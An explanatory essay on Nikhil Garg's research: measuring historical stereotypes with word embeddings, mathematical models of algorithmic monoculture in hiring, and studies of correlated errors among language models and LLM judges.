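# Nikhil Garg on algorithmic monoculture, recommender systems and the societal effects of AI

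## Garg's research and his 2018 study of stereotypes in text

Nikhil Garg works at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's campus in New York City, where he is an assistant professor in the field of operations research and information engineering. He finished a doctorate at Stanford in 2020 and then did postdoctoral work at Berkeley. He studies the effects of algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a school place, a nursing-home bed or a visit from the city's tree crews. Some of these are recommender systems, software that chooses which items, such as posts, jobs or schools, to show each user. He also works on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers evaluate people with the same algorithm, or with algorithms that make similar errors. In a polyculture, each decision-maker evaluates people independently, so their errors are unrelated. The concern about monoculture is systemic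 exclusion, in which every decision-maker a person applies to rejects that person.

Garg writes mathematical models of systems such as hiring markets, analyses data, and builds systems with public agencies such as New York City's schools. Most of his papers have co-authors, and his students are often the first authors. MIT LIDS's abstract for his November 2025 talk, *Recommendations in High-Stakes Settings*, lists fairness, limited capacity and monoculture as the societal problems he is trying to solve. Princeton University's *Recommendations in the NYC High School Match (and other high-stakes settings)*, for a March 2026 talk, repeats the list and adds the sameness of language models' output. In his talks, posts and papers, Garg does not appear to have stated a view on catastrophic risk from AI or on how governments should regulate it.

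As a graduate student, Garg wrote *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (2018) with the historian Londa Schiebinger, the linguist Dan Jurafsky and the data scientist James Zou. They used mostly old printed text to try to measure how American attitudes to women and ethnic minorities changed over the 20th century, for much of which surveys are scarce. Zou had earlier worked on removing stereotypes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which software represents words. According to Stanford News (2018), Schiebinger read that work and contacted him. The group then measured the stereotypes instead of removing them, reasoning that if embeddings pick up the prejudices in the text they are built from, embeddings built from 1910s text should show the prejudices of the 1910s.

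### From text to a score

An embedding represents each word as a few hundred numbers, which can be pictured as the word's position in space. A program learns these numbers from the words that appear nearby. *Speciesism in everyday language* illustrates this with the sentence "please put the knife on the table". The word "knife" is hidden, and a small neural network guesses it from the words on either side. After each guess, the program adjusts the numbers to make the right word more likely next time. Over millions of sentences, words that appear in similar contexts end up close together. Garg and colleagues mainly used a variant called skip-gram, which instead predicts the neighbouring words from the word itself.

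To score a word for gender, the researchers first averaged the positions of 20 words for men ("he", "son", "uncle") and, separately, 20 words for women ("she", "daughter", "aunt"). Then they measured how far the word lies from each average and subtracted:

$$\text{score}(w)=\lVert w-v_{\text{men}}\rVert-\lVert w-v_{\text{women}}\rVert$$

A positive score means the word sits closer to the women's words. (The paper's prose summary has the subtraction the other way round, which would flip the sign. The formula in its methods section agrees with the one above.)

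In a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, the men's average is at (1, 0) and the women's is at (0, 1). A word's score is its distance to the men's point minus its distance to the women's. "Nurse", at (0.6, 0.8), is 0.89 from the men's point and 0.63 from the women's, so it scores +0.26. "Engineer", at (0.96, 0.28), has distances of 0.28 and 1.20, so it scores −0.92. The average score is −0.33, which means the list leans male. Real differences are far smaller.

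The researchers used 20 surnames each to represent white, Asian and Hispanic Americans. The Asian surnames are mostly Chinese. The researchers left out Black Americans because their method produced nearly the same surnames for Black and white people. This omission is a large gap in a study of American ethnic stereotypes.

For the historical analysis, the group used nine sets of vectors, one per decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, which Jurafsky and two other colleagues had already trained on Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English. For the present day, the group used vectors trained on about 100 billion words of Google News. They also trained their own on 1.8 million *New York Times* articles from 1988 to 2005.

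### The fit with census and survey data

A distance between points is useful only if it tracks a fact outside the text, so Garg and colleagues compared their scores with census data on each group's share of each occupation and with available surveys. They reported r², the share of variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line relation with the other (1 is a perfect fit, 0 is none).

| What the scores were compared with | r² |
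|---|---|
| Women's share of occupations, 2015 (Google News) | 0.499 |
| Women's share of occupations, each decade 1910s–1990s | at least 0.123 |
| Hispanic share of occupations, 2010 | 0.279 |
| Asian share of occupations, 2010 | 0.065 |
| Crowdworkers' ratings of how "male" or "female" a job is | 0.655 |
| Survey ratings of 230 adjectives by gender, 1977 and 1990 | at least 0.095 |
| Princeton students' stereotypes of Chinese people, 1933–1969 | 0.146 |
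| Change in those stereotypes between 1933 and 1969 | 0.472 |

The gender fit in modern news is decent for such a crude measure. The Asian occupational fit is close to zero, though it narrowly passes the usual test of statistical significance.

The crowdworkers' ratings are the most important evidence that the score captures stereotypes and not only the makeup of each occupation's workforce. Across the same occupations, the r² was 0.655 for the ratings and 0.452 for census shares. Where a job's score differed from what its census share would predict, the crowdworkers' rating tended to differ in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.811. But this test covers only one modern embedding, and it can't be repeated for the 1920s because people from that time can't be surveyed.

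The results also depend on the text used to train the word vectors. In the preprint of the same paper, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) reported an r² of 0.462 for women's occupations with vectors trained on Google News, but only 0.127 with vectors trained on a general web crawl and 0.085 with vectors trained on Wikipedia and newswire.

Reading the scores as history also requires a given score to mean roughly the same thing in 1910 as in 1990. The published paper supports this by fitting one line to all the decades at once (r² of 0.236) and showing that adding a separate term for each decade raises r² only to 0.298. The preprint, which put census shares on a different scale, offers weaker support because the slope linking score to workforce falls from 47 in the 1910s to 22 in the 1990s. The standard errors are about 10 and 8, so the drop could be partly noise. If the drop is real,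 the same score corresponded to a more lopsided workforce early in the century than late in the century.

### Women and Asian Americans over nine decades

Garg and colleagues used the score to rank several hundred adjectives by how close they were to the women's words in each decade, then compared the decades. Neighbouring decades had similar rankings, except that the rankings changed sharply between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement. This was the largest change between any two adjacent decades.

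Adjectives for competence, such as "intelligent" and "logical", became more closely associated with women from the 1960s on, but by only 0.005 per decade. A straight-line projection put them at parity between women and men shortly after 2020. Adjectives for physical appearance showed no significant change. Stereotypes of women changed more than they faded. The words closest to women included "charming", "placid" and "delicate" in the 1910s, and "maternal", "caring" and "emotional" in the 1990s.

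The results for Asian surnames are more dramatic. In the 1910s, "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel" were among the ten adjectives closest to Asian surnames relative to white ones. By the 1990s, the list included "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive". Garg told Stanford News that "the starkness of the change" stood out to him. The adjectives as a whole shifted twice, between the 1950s and 1960s and between the 1970s and 1980s, and the paper links both shifts to immigration and the growth of a second generation. The association between Asian surnames and words used for outsiders weakened fairly steadily, except around the Second World War.

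Single words in these lists are weak evidence. The 1990s list contains both "passive" and "active", and Garg and his coauthors warn that individual rankings are noisy. The dating is also imprecise. They tie the first shift in stereotypes of Asians to the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1965, but the 1960s vectors pool text from the whole decade, half of it older than the law. They call this part of the work exploratory and do not claim to have identified causes.

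### What printed text can show about a society

Published text is better evidence of what people wrote and printed than of what most people thought. Garg and colleagues concede that writing from 1910 may not reflect popular attitudes, and they treat the fit with census data as a partial safeguard. But a match with who worked as a nurse is weak evidence of whether a farmer in Ohio thought women illogical. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a study in which people converse with a model limited to pre-1930 text, illustrates the sampling problem. Surviving collections over-represent literate and well-connected groups, and archiving, scanning and text recognition can compound the skew.

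An embedding also doesn't record who is speaking or why. A novel with a villain named Wong, a missionary's letter about a Mr Wong and an editorial attacking anti-Chinese prejudice all contribute to the same vector. So a word's closeness to a group shows that the two appear in similar contexts, but a historian still has to read the books to learn whether the writers endorsed the link.

The measure itself is also flawed. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, cite the 2018 study as a representative example of the method they criticise. They scored the vocabulary of English Wikipedia for gender, then shuffled all its words at random and scored it again. Shuffling preserves each word's count but destroys its context, so the shuffled text cannot contain stereotypes. Common words still scored as male under both standard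 training methods, probably because embeddings encode how often a word occurs and "he" appears 11.8 million times in that corpus, compared with 3.5 million for "she". Their score uses the angle between vectors and Garg's uses the distance, but Garg's group had found that the two versions correlate above 0.95 in most cases, so the objection also applies to his study.

The problem looks worse for ethnicity. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. For each area, they measured how much nearer Black names were to unpleasant words than white names were, using the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which is similar to Garg's score. The result correlated at 0.23 with residents' average implicit bias in a separate psychological test. When the researchers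 controlled for how often Black names appeared in the tweets, the correlation fell to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant. Embeddings tend to group rare words with negative ones and common words with positive ones, so a name can appear disliked because it is rare.

The frequency effect could account for some of the Asian-American finding. As immigration grew, Asian surnames presumably became more common in American print, and that alone would pull them away from "barbaric" and toward milder words. Neither team of critics reran the historical analysis, so their results do not show how much of the trend the effect explains. A check on word counts in the preprint found that the spread of vectors within each name list stayed fairly steady over time. That rules out a simple loss of quality, but the check could miss a slow drift in frequency. The Princeton surveys are a better defence,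 since the adjectives that students dropped or adopted between 1933 and 1969 moved in the embeddings too. However, that test uses at most 15 adjectives, and if students mainly dropped the unpleasant ones, the frequency effect would produce much the same pattern.

Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, offer a more general but qualified defence. They surveyed 247 people about 57 identities, such as "judge" and "thug", on seventeen dimensions, and found that embeddings matched the answers well on average. The match was much better for gender than for race, and better for extreme and widely shared beliefs. (They quote Garg's 0.65 and 0.15 as correlations, but those are r² values. The correlations are about 0.81 and 0.38.) *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that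 retraining an embedding from a different random starting point left gender associations intact but often changed whether racial associations were significant. These findings make the gender half of the 2018 study considerably more trustworthy than the ethnic half.

### How researchers measure such associations now

Some researchers have gone back to counting words. Valentini and colleagues recommend measuring how much more likely a word is to appear near words for women than near words for men. When they shuffled the text, this measure showed no clear dependence on word frequency. It is easy to check by hand but misses synonyms. *Sexist textbooks*, a 2024 analysis of 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries, uses plain counts alongside embeddings and describes the counts as crude, since they register "he went to the doctor" as a male doctor. Researchers also still use embedding tests. *Detecting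 gender bias in Arabic text through word embeddings*, from 2025, is part of the work on languages where every noun has a grammatical gender, which can distort the measurement of social gender.

The larger change is that researchers can now question a language model directly. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) had models rate two varieties of Dutch, one of them an urban street language. Most models' ratings of the two on social class differed by more than 40 points on average. Such answers describe the model as its developer trained it, and are at best indirect evidence about the society whose text it was trained on. A polite answer may also hide an association. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) examines this problem by comparing survey experiments on people and on models.

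The nearest successor to Garg's method for studying the past is a language model trained only on period text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained several on Polish from before 1918. Prompted with a period phrase about "the Jewish question" in Galicia, one model produced the stock figure of the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger one wrote sober demographic analysis with invented and contradictory numbers. This was a single prompt that named the topic, so it shows that the prejudice can be elicited, but not how common it was.

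*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests such models with 866 questions built from 187 English-language texts of 1831–1930. Many questions specify a speaker as well as a date, because people in the same period disagreed. For example, an Indian nationalist historian of 1922 and a colonial commission of 1882 give opposite answers about how much Western education in India owed to the British politician Macaulay, and a single embedding of the period would blend the two. Models trained only on historical text did best when the researchers scored the probability each model gave to authentic answers. Commercial models did better at writing their own answers, but no model was fully convincing.

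## What a mathematical model says about employers sharing one algorithm

Garg's work on monoculture is mostly mathematical and builds on a surprising result about two firms. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can make hiring worse even when the algorithm doesn't fail. This differs from the usual worry that a shared algorithm will fail everywhere at once, as one pathogen can wipe out a region's only crop.

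In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both firms. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in a random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the algorithm's second choice. If it used its own recruiter instead, it would often get that recruiter's first choice. In many standard models of noisy ranking, when two equally accurate lists disagree about who is best, either list's first choice is better on average than its second. So a firm benefits from using the same algorithm as its rival only if the algorithm is accurate enough to make up for this disadvantage.

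At the break-even point, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with the algorithm's list or a recruiter's. But it would do better if the rival went back to a recruiter, because a rival with a worse list leaves better candidates for the other firm. Neither firm considers the harm its choice does to the other, so if the algorithm is slightly more accurate than the break-even level, both adopt it and make worse hires on average than if they had kept their recruiters. With only two firms, this loss is modest. A much more accurate algorithm would still lead to better hires than the two recruiters would.

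### A market with many firms

Kenny Peng, also at Cornell Tech, and Garg model a market with many firms in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, a paper for the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Each applicant has a true value, v, which is the same for every firm. Firms cannot see v, only a score equal to v plus random noise. The number of jobs is fixed, smaller than the number of applicants, and split equally among m firms. Applicants rank the firms in random order and prefer any job to none. Under monoculture, an applicant has the same score at every firm, while under polyculture each firm's score has its own independent noise.

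The outcome is a stable matching, an assignment of applicants to firms in which no applicant and firm would both prefer each other to what they have. Each firm has a cutoff, the lowest score at which it makes an offer, and applicants accept the offer they like best. The cutoffs sit at the level that exactly fills the jobs. Because the firms are interchangeable, they all have the same cutoff, P. An applicant gets a job under monoculture if

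$$v+X>P_{\text{mono}}$$

and under polyculture if

$$v+\max(X_1,\dots,X_m)>P_{\text{poly}}$$

where each X is a draw of noise. One score decides the matter under monoculture, and the best of m scores decides it under polyculture. Someone with many independent scores has many chances of a lucky one, so the polyculture cutoff has to be higher to fill the same number of jobs.

A calculation from the model shows how much this matters. Suppose values are uniform between 0 and 1, noise is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, and 25 firms have jobs for half the applicants. Under monoculture, the cutoff is 0.5, and an applicant of value v clears it with probability v. Firms therefore hire some weak applicants and miss some strong ones, and the mean value of the people they hire is 0.667. Under polyculture, an applicant goes without a job only if all 25 scores fall short. For anyone with a chance of an offer,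 the probability of that is

$$(P_{\text{poly}}+0.5-v)^{25}$$

The jobs fill when the cutoff is about 0.96, and the applicants hired have a mean value of 0.749. Hiring the best half of the applicants would give a mean of 0.75.

| Applicant's value | Chance of a job, monoculture (always the first choice) | Chance of a job, polyculture | Chance of the first choice, polyculture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
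| 0.5 | 50% | 62% | 4% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 98% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 90% | over 99.9% | 44% |

### Better hires or better-liked jobs

Polyculture works well for firms because an applicant's highest score out of many noisy ones can be very informative about their value. In the example, the largest of 25 noise draws is usually close to 0.5. An applicant's best score is therefore close to v + 0.5, and ranking people by their best scores is nearly the same as ranking them by value. Peng and Garg prove that as the number of firms grows, the chance of getting a job approaches 1 for everyone above a certain value and 0 for everyone below it. The proof requires noise with a light tail, meaning extreme errors are rare enough that the largest of many draws settles near a predictable number. Uniform and bell-curve noise both qualify.

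The firms reach this result without sharing information, even though each firm's own scores can be very poor. Much of the gain appears with only a few firms. In the example, the mean value hired is 0.696 with two firms and 0.730 with five. Under monoculture, it stays at 0.667 for any number of firms, because they all use the same score.

Applicants who find work do better under monoculture. Anyone whose shared score clears the cutoff gets an offer from every firm and takes their favourite. Under polyculture, an applicant may get offers from only some firms, and only about 29% of the people hired in the example get their first choice. An applicant of value 0.9 has to weigh the near-certainty of some job under polyculture against a 90% chance of the job they most want under monoculture. An applicant of value 0.4 should prefer monoculture, because the shared algorithm may overrate them. Economists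 had already found a similar pattern in school lotteries, where giving each child one lottery number for all schools puts more children in their first choice than drawing a new number at each school.

The guarantee of a first choice depends on applicants wanting different firms, because a firm that everyone prefers can't hire them all. In a longer early version of the paper, Peng and Garg (2023) simulated markets in which applicants' tastes overlap. Fewer applicants got their first choice under either arrangement, but they still got jobs they liked more on average under monoculture, and firms still made better hires under polyculture.

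Extra applications help only under polyculture, because under monoculture an applicant gets the same score from every firm. In the worked example, an applicant of value 0.6 has a 60% chance of a job under monoculture whether they apply to one firm or all 25. Under polyculture, if everyone else applies to all 25, their chance is 14% with one application, 53% with five and 98% with 25. This matters for fairness because applying takes time and money. Peng and Garg cite figures from the Common App, an American college application service, showing that students who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. Uneven application numbers also hurt the firms, since an applicant's best score may be high because they applied to many firms rather than because of their ability.

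### When some errors are enormous

The accuracy result reverses if the noise has a heavy tail, so that a few errors are enormous. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, compare the market to a teacher who gives many tests and ranks students by their best mark instead of their average. With heavy-tailed noise, the best mark mostly measures luck. As the number of firms grows, almost every applicant will be greatly overrated by some firm, and each applicant's chance of a job approaches the number of jobs divided by the number of applicants. Polyculture then fills jobs nearly at random, and hiring by a single noisy score would select better applicants.

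This holds whichever firms applicants prefer. Exponential noise falls between the two cases, and adding firms changed little in simulations that used it. The argument for polyculture therefore depends on how employers' errors are distributed, which neither paper measures in real hiring. Interview marks out of ten can't be wrong by more than ten, which favours the light-tailed case, but the number of firms needed for a clear benefit could still be large.

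Peng and Garg tested their predictions on census data, using income above a threshold as a stand-in for an applicant's value. They trained 45 simple models, each on a different pair of facts about a person, and kept the 20 most accurate. They then simulated five firms, each hiring 1,000 people from a pool of 13,593 Texans. In 47 of 50 randomly chosen sets of five models, the firms hired more high earners when each used a different model than when they all shared any one of the five. In all 50 sets, applicants got jobs they liked better when the firms shared a model.

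With Californian data, polyculture beat the best shared model in only 19 of 50 sets, though it beat the shared models' average in 44. Peng and Garg suggest this may be because the errors in California did not have a light enough tail.

### Whether sharing shuts more people out

The best-known objection to monoculture concerns the people it rejects. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that one employer with an arbitrary rule, such as interviewing only people who wear purple shoelaces, usually wrongs nobody, because rejected applicants can try elsewhere. If every employer uses the same rule, those applicants are shut out of a whole field of work. Creel and Hellman think this does enough harm to require a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. They add that even a sensible rule may not justify so much harm,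 and that rival algorithms trained on the same data may reject the same people.

Creel (2025) warned in a talk at MIT, *Ethics of Algorithmic Monoculture and Systemic Exclusion*, that a person could be wrongly rejected "again and again". *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which Creel co-wrote, found that one vendor's algorithms rejected some applicants everywhere they applied, and that this happened more often than chance would predict.

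Peng and Garg reply that if ten people apply for five jobs and the firms fill them all, five people go without, however the firms choose. Sharing an algorithm doesn't raise that number, but it does change who is left out. In the worked example, monoculture leaves a quarter of the best half of applicants without jobs, compared with about 3% under polyculture, and gives their places to weaker applicants. Strong applicants whom the shared algorithm misjudges therefore have a real complaint.

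The reply is sound for university places and for firms with a set number of vacancies. It works less well for loans, which Creel and Hellman also discuss, because a bank may lend to everyone above a fixed score. Independent scoring would then give more people at least one approval.

The number of applications that a human reads isn't fixed either, and Creel has concentrated her argument on this point. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, discuss an unpublished manuscript in which Creel counts applicants as having had a chance only if their score guarantees that a human will consider them. If firms use different screening algorithms, more people reach a human at some firm. Creel argues that the people shut out could reasonably reject the system if an alternative that imposes little burden, such as some randomness in each firm's screening, would reduce the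 exclusion. She takes no official position on whether human consideration is good in itself.

Brian Hedden, a philosopher, and Manish Raghavan, who also co-wrote the 2021 paper, are not persuaded. They point out that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance when the season began, and that having a human read an application does little for someone who doesn't get the job. They allow that an interview can give practice and encouragement. But they study markets in which algorithms do all the ranking. If human readers often disagree with the algorithm, which applicants reach them affects who gets hired, and a model without human readers can't capture that.

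Repeated rejection is another difficulty for the reply, because Peng and Garg model only one round of hiring. A shared algorithm that underrates someone this year may do so again next year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a good algorithm's ranking changes as people gain experience, and that an accurate polyculture could also reject the same people every year. The worked example partly supports them, since polyculture never hires the applicant of value 0.4. But that applicant is in the weaker half. Monoculture could repeatedly reject someone of value 0.9, which is much closer to what Creel and Hellman object to.

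### How far the accuracy argument reaches

Hedden and Raghavan find the argument about accuracy more convincing than the one about exclusion, but think it proves less than it seems to. Real evaluators' errors are correlated. Recruiters tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with foreign accents, and algorithms often learn from overlapping data. The more the errors overlap, the smaller polyculture's advantage becomes. Garg has since helped measure how often language models make the same mistakes.

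Peng and Garg compare a market in which every firm must share a score with one in which none does. In practice, firms can choose how to evaluate people, and a firm could profit by looking for good people whom the shared algorithm misses. Hedden and Raghavan cite a 2025 result by Kleinberg and colleagues that, when firms choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the best achievable total value is at most twice what the firms reach by following their own interests. Hedden and Raghavan call the possible harm modest and say that the gap can be much smaller outside unusual cases. But the bound alone is weak reassurance, because it would allow a market to lose half its potential value.

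A single algorithm can also combine many others. In the worked example, it could give each applicant the highest of their 25 independent scores. Firms would then hire exactly the same people as under polyculture, and everyone hired would get their first choice, because every firm would use the same score. Polyculture's advantage in the model comes from assessing each person 25 times instead of once, as ordinary monoculture does.

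Hedden and Raghavan tested a version of this idea by simulation. They drew values for 1,000 candidates from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and added bell-curve noise with half that standard deviation to each score. In one set of runs, the firms hired one after another, and in the other, each firm filled ten jobs through a stable matching. The combined algorithm used the average of all the firms' scores. Over 1,000 runs for each number of firms, it always produced the best hires. Polyculture's hires were nearly as good, and ordinary monoculture's were worse.

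The simulation gives the combined algorithm every firm's information at no cost. Real firms collect different information, such as personality test results at one and social media searches at another, and a single vendor may not find it worthwhile to gather it all. Hedden and Raghavan accept that combining it may not be practical. Their result is a good argument against treating monoculture as inherently inaccurate, but it is of little use for judging the hiring software that firms can buy today.

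### What the model leaves out

Peng and Garg say that their results do not address racial or socioeconomic bias that a shared algorithm could spread, but the model can be extended to include it. Suppose every algorithm in the worked example scores members of one small group 0.1 too low. Independent scores can't cancel an error that they all contain, so the group loses about ten jobs per 100 members under both monoculture and polyculture. Monoculture spreads the loss across most of the group, while polyculture concentrates it on people near the threshold, so that a member of value 0.55 goes from a 90% chance of a job to none. If only one of the 25 algorithms is biased, polyculture prevents almost all of the loss, but the group still bears the full loss if every employer uses that algorithm.

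The model also assumes that every firm wants the same people. A hospital and a bank value different skills, and even two banks may need different kinds of employee. Peng and Garg expect monoculture to do worse when firms want different people, because a shared score would give less weight to strengths that matter to only one firm. They leave the question to future work.

The model also leaves out learning from experience. An applicant whom no firm hires never gets a chance to prove the score wrong. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture, and they studied it with a simulation in which 1,000 people take turns choosing between two options of unknown quality. Each person picks the option with the better record so far. When everyone saw the same record, a run of bad luck could lead them all to abandon the better option. Separate groups that kept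 their own records were more likely to keep trying the better option and identified it more often.

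## What tests on language models and hiring records show

The case for polyculture depends on employers making unrelated errors, but employers that use language models from different companies may still make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, 2025) found that different models often give the same wrong answer, and that accurate models do so more than weak ones.

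The team used three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards that rank models by their scores on multiple-choice exam questions. The Hugging Face leaderboard supplied 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and Stanford's Helm leaderboard supplied 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions with four options. For the third dataset, 20 models rated how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers rated 450 of these 1,800 pairs by hand for comparison.

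### How often models share a wrong answer

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right. If each gets 90% right and their errors are unrelated, they still agree on at least 81% of the questions. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong option.

On Helm questions that both models missed, the average pair chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, the average pair did so 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, though neither company has published any link between them.

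For each résumé, the researchers took the gap between each model's rating and the human rating, then correlated these gaps across models. A typical pair of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. That figure is probably too high, because a mistaken human rating adds the same error to every model's gap.

When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture (the network's underlying design) added about 8 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more often when wrong, and this effect was larger on Helm. There, the team's regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy raises predicted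 agreement from 40% to 45%.

Chance is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Answer keys also contain mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a question whose listed answer is B, but all four models tested chose D. Such questions could make accurate models look especially alike, because they make up a larger share of an accurate model's apparent errors.

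Garg has since questioned these measurements himself. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards and accounted for some questions being harder than others. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and two unrelated models each get 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right. Each model is right half the time, so if we ignore difficulty, we would expect them to both be right or both be wrong on half the questions. Accounting for difficulty raises that expected share to 82%. When Jo and colleagues estimated a difficulty for every answer option, much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some turned slightly negative.

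The models may have little in common except that the same questions are hard for them. But the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers, so if every model makes the same mistake for the same bad reason, the method counts the question as hard. OpenAI's models looked almost unrelated when the researchers analyzed them alone, but correlated when the data included other companies' models. Jo and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right for Helm. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so every estimate of monoculture depends on the analyst's choice of baseline.

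If every model misjudges an applicant's unusual résumé, the applicant is shut out whether the models learned the same flaw from their training data or the résumé is hard to assess. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, because a different model won't help with a résumé that is hard for all of them, but a human reader might.

### Models that grade other models

Developers often use one language model to grade the answers of another, a practice known as LLM-as-judge. Kim and colleagues tested a simple version in which the judge's own answers serve as the answer key. If the judge and the model choose the same wrong option, the judge marks it correct. If the model is right and the judge is wrong, the judge marks the model's answer incorrect.

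An example with invented numbers shows how shared errors inflate a score. Out of 100 four-option questions, the judge gets 80 right and a weaker model gets 60 right. Both are right on 55, so the judge accepts those answers and wrongly rejects the model's other 5 correct ones. Both are wrong on 15. If they choose the same wrong option on a third of those, as expected by chance, the judge accepts 5 wrong answers and the model scores 60, which matches its true accuracy. If they agree on 60% of those, as the average pair did on Helm, the judge accepts 9 wrong answers and the model scores 64.

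The judges in the study consistently overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from their own company. They underrated stronger models, because a judge marks a right answer wrong when it gets the question wrong itself. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against questions with known answers. In practice, a judge usually reads and assesses an answer, so the error may be larger or smaller than they measured.

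Using several judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers, using examples that already had a reference choice. Their judges included much newer models than Kim's. They then estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth, given the number of judges n and the average correlation between their errors ρ:

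$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The judges in the last row come from three different companies, yet all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Among the six stronger models, pairs from different companies were about as correlated as pairs from the same company. A panel of these six was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding the five small models raised that to 3.8. But the majority vote of the three judges in the last row was right slightly more often than that of the mixed panel (93.3% against 91.5%).

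Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for difficulty, which they measured by the small models' errors, and the correlation among the stronger models hardly changed. This partly answers Jo and colleagues, though different examples may be hard for weak and strong models. Mislabelled examples remain a concern. Randomly changing up to 10% of the labels made little difference, but the researchers ran that check on the small models, which err on more than a third of the examples. For judges that err on only 8%, a few wrong labels could account for much of the overlap.

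### Whether newer models are still converging

The models Kim and colleagues tested all date from 2024 or earlier, and multiple-choice questions test only a narrow part of what models do. Studies from 2026 suggest that the convergence has continued and extends to other kinds of task.

Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, compared the sentences that 18 models picked out of texts with those that human readers picked. Two models from 2024 had an agreement score of 0.056, two from 2026 had a score of 0.178, and two readers had a score of 0.040. Newer models also agreed more with readers, but that agreement levelled off at about the same level as between two readers. Because no choice of sentence is wrong, the scores measure similar taste rather than shared error.

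*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures error in rough numerical estimates, where models have no options to choose from. The average errors of 15 small models correlated at about 0.65 after the researchers limited the influence of extreme cases. Faulty reference answers were not the main cause of the correlation. Models from the same family were no more alike than others, which fits Hossain's finding about companies. An employer can't count on getting an independent opinion by switching to another company's model.

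### A simulated job market

Kim and colleagues used their résumé ratings to test the predictions of Peng and Garg's theory. They compared five ways for firms to rank applicants:

- every firm uses the same randomly chosen model;
- each firm uses a random model from the same company;
- each firm uses one of the latest models from five companies;
- each firm uses a random model from the full set of 20;
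- each firm ranks applicants at random.

In one test, every firm had the same job description and interviewed the top quarter of its ranking of applicants. If all firms shared one model, 75% of applicants would get no interview, however many firms there were. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would get none. When 20 firms used randomly chosen models, about 20% got none. Much of this exclusion could be legitimate, because firms that rank at random also interview unsuitable people, and careful recruiters working independently would turn down some of the same applicants.

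The other tests assigned applicants to jobs through a stable matching, usually with 60 applicants and 30 firms that each hired one person. As the theory predicted, when all the firms shared a model, applicants who found work got jobs they liked more, and extra applications helped less. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to get a job when firms shared a model, and about seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random. The theory predicts no benefit at all from extra applications under monoculture. The simulation probably still showed some benefit because each firm had only one job, so an applicant who applied to a single firm could lose out to one stronger rival.

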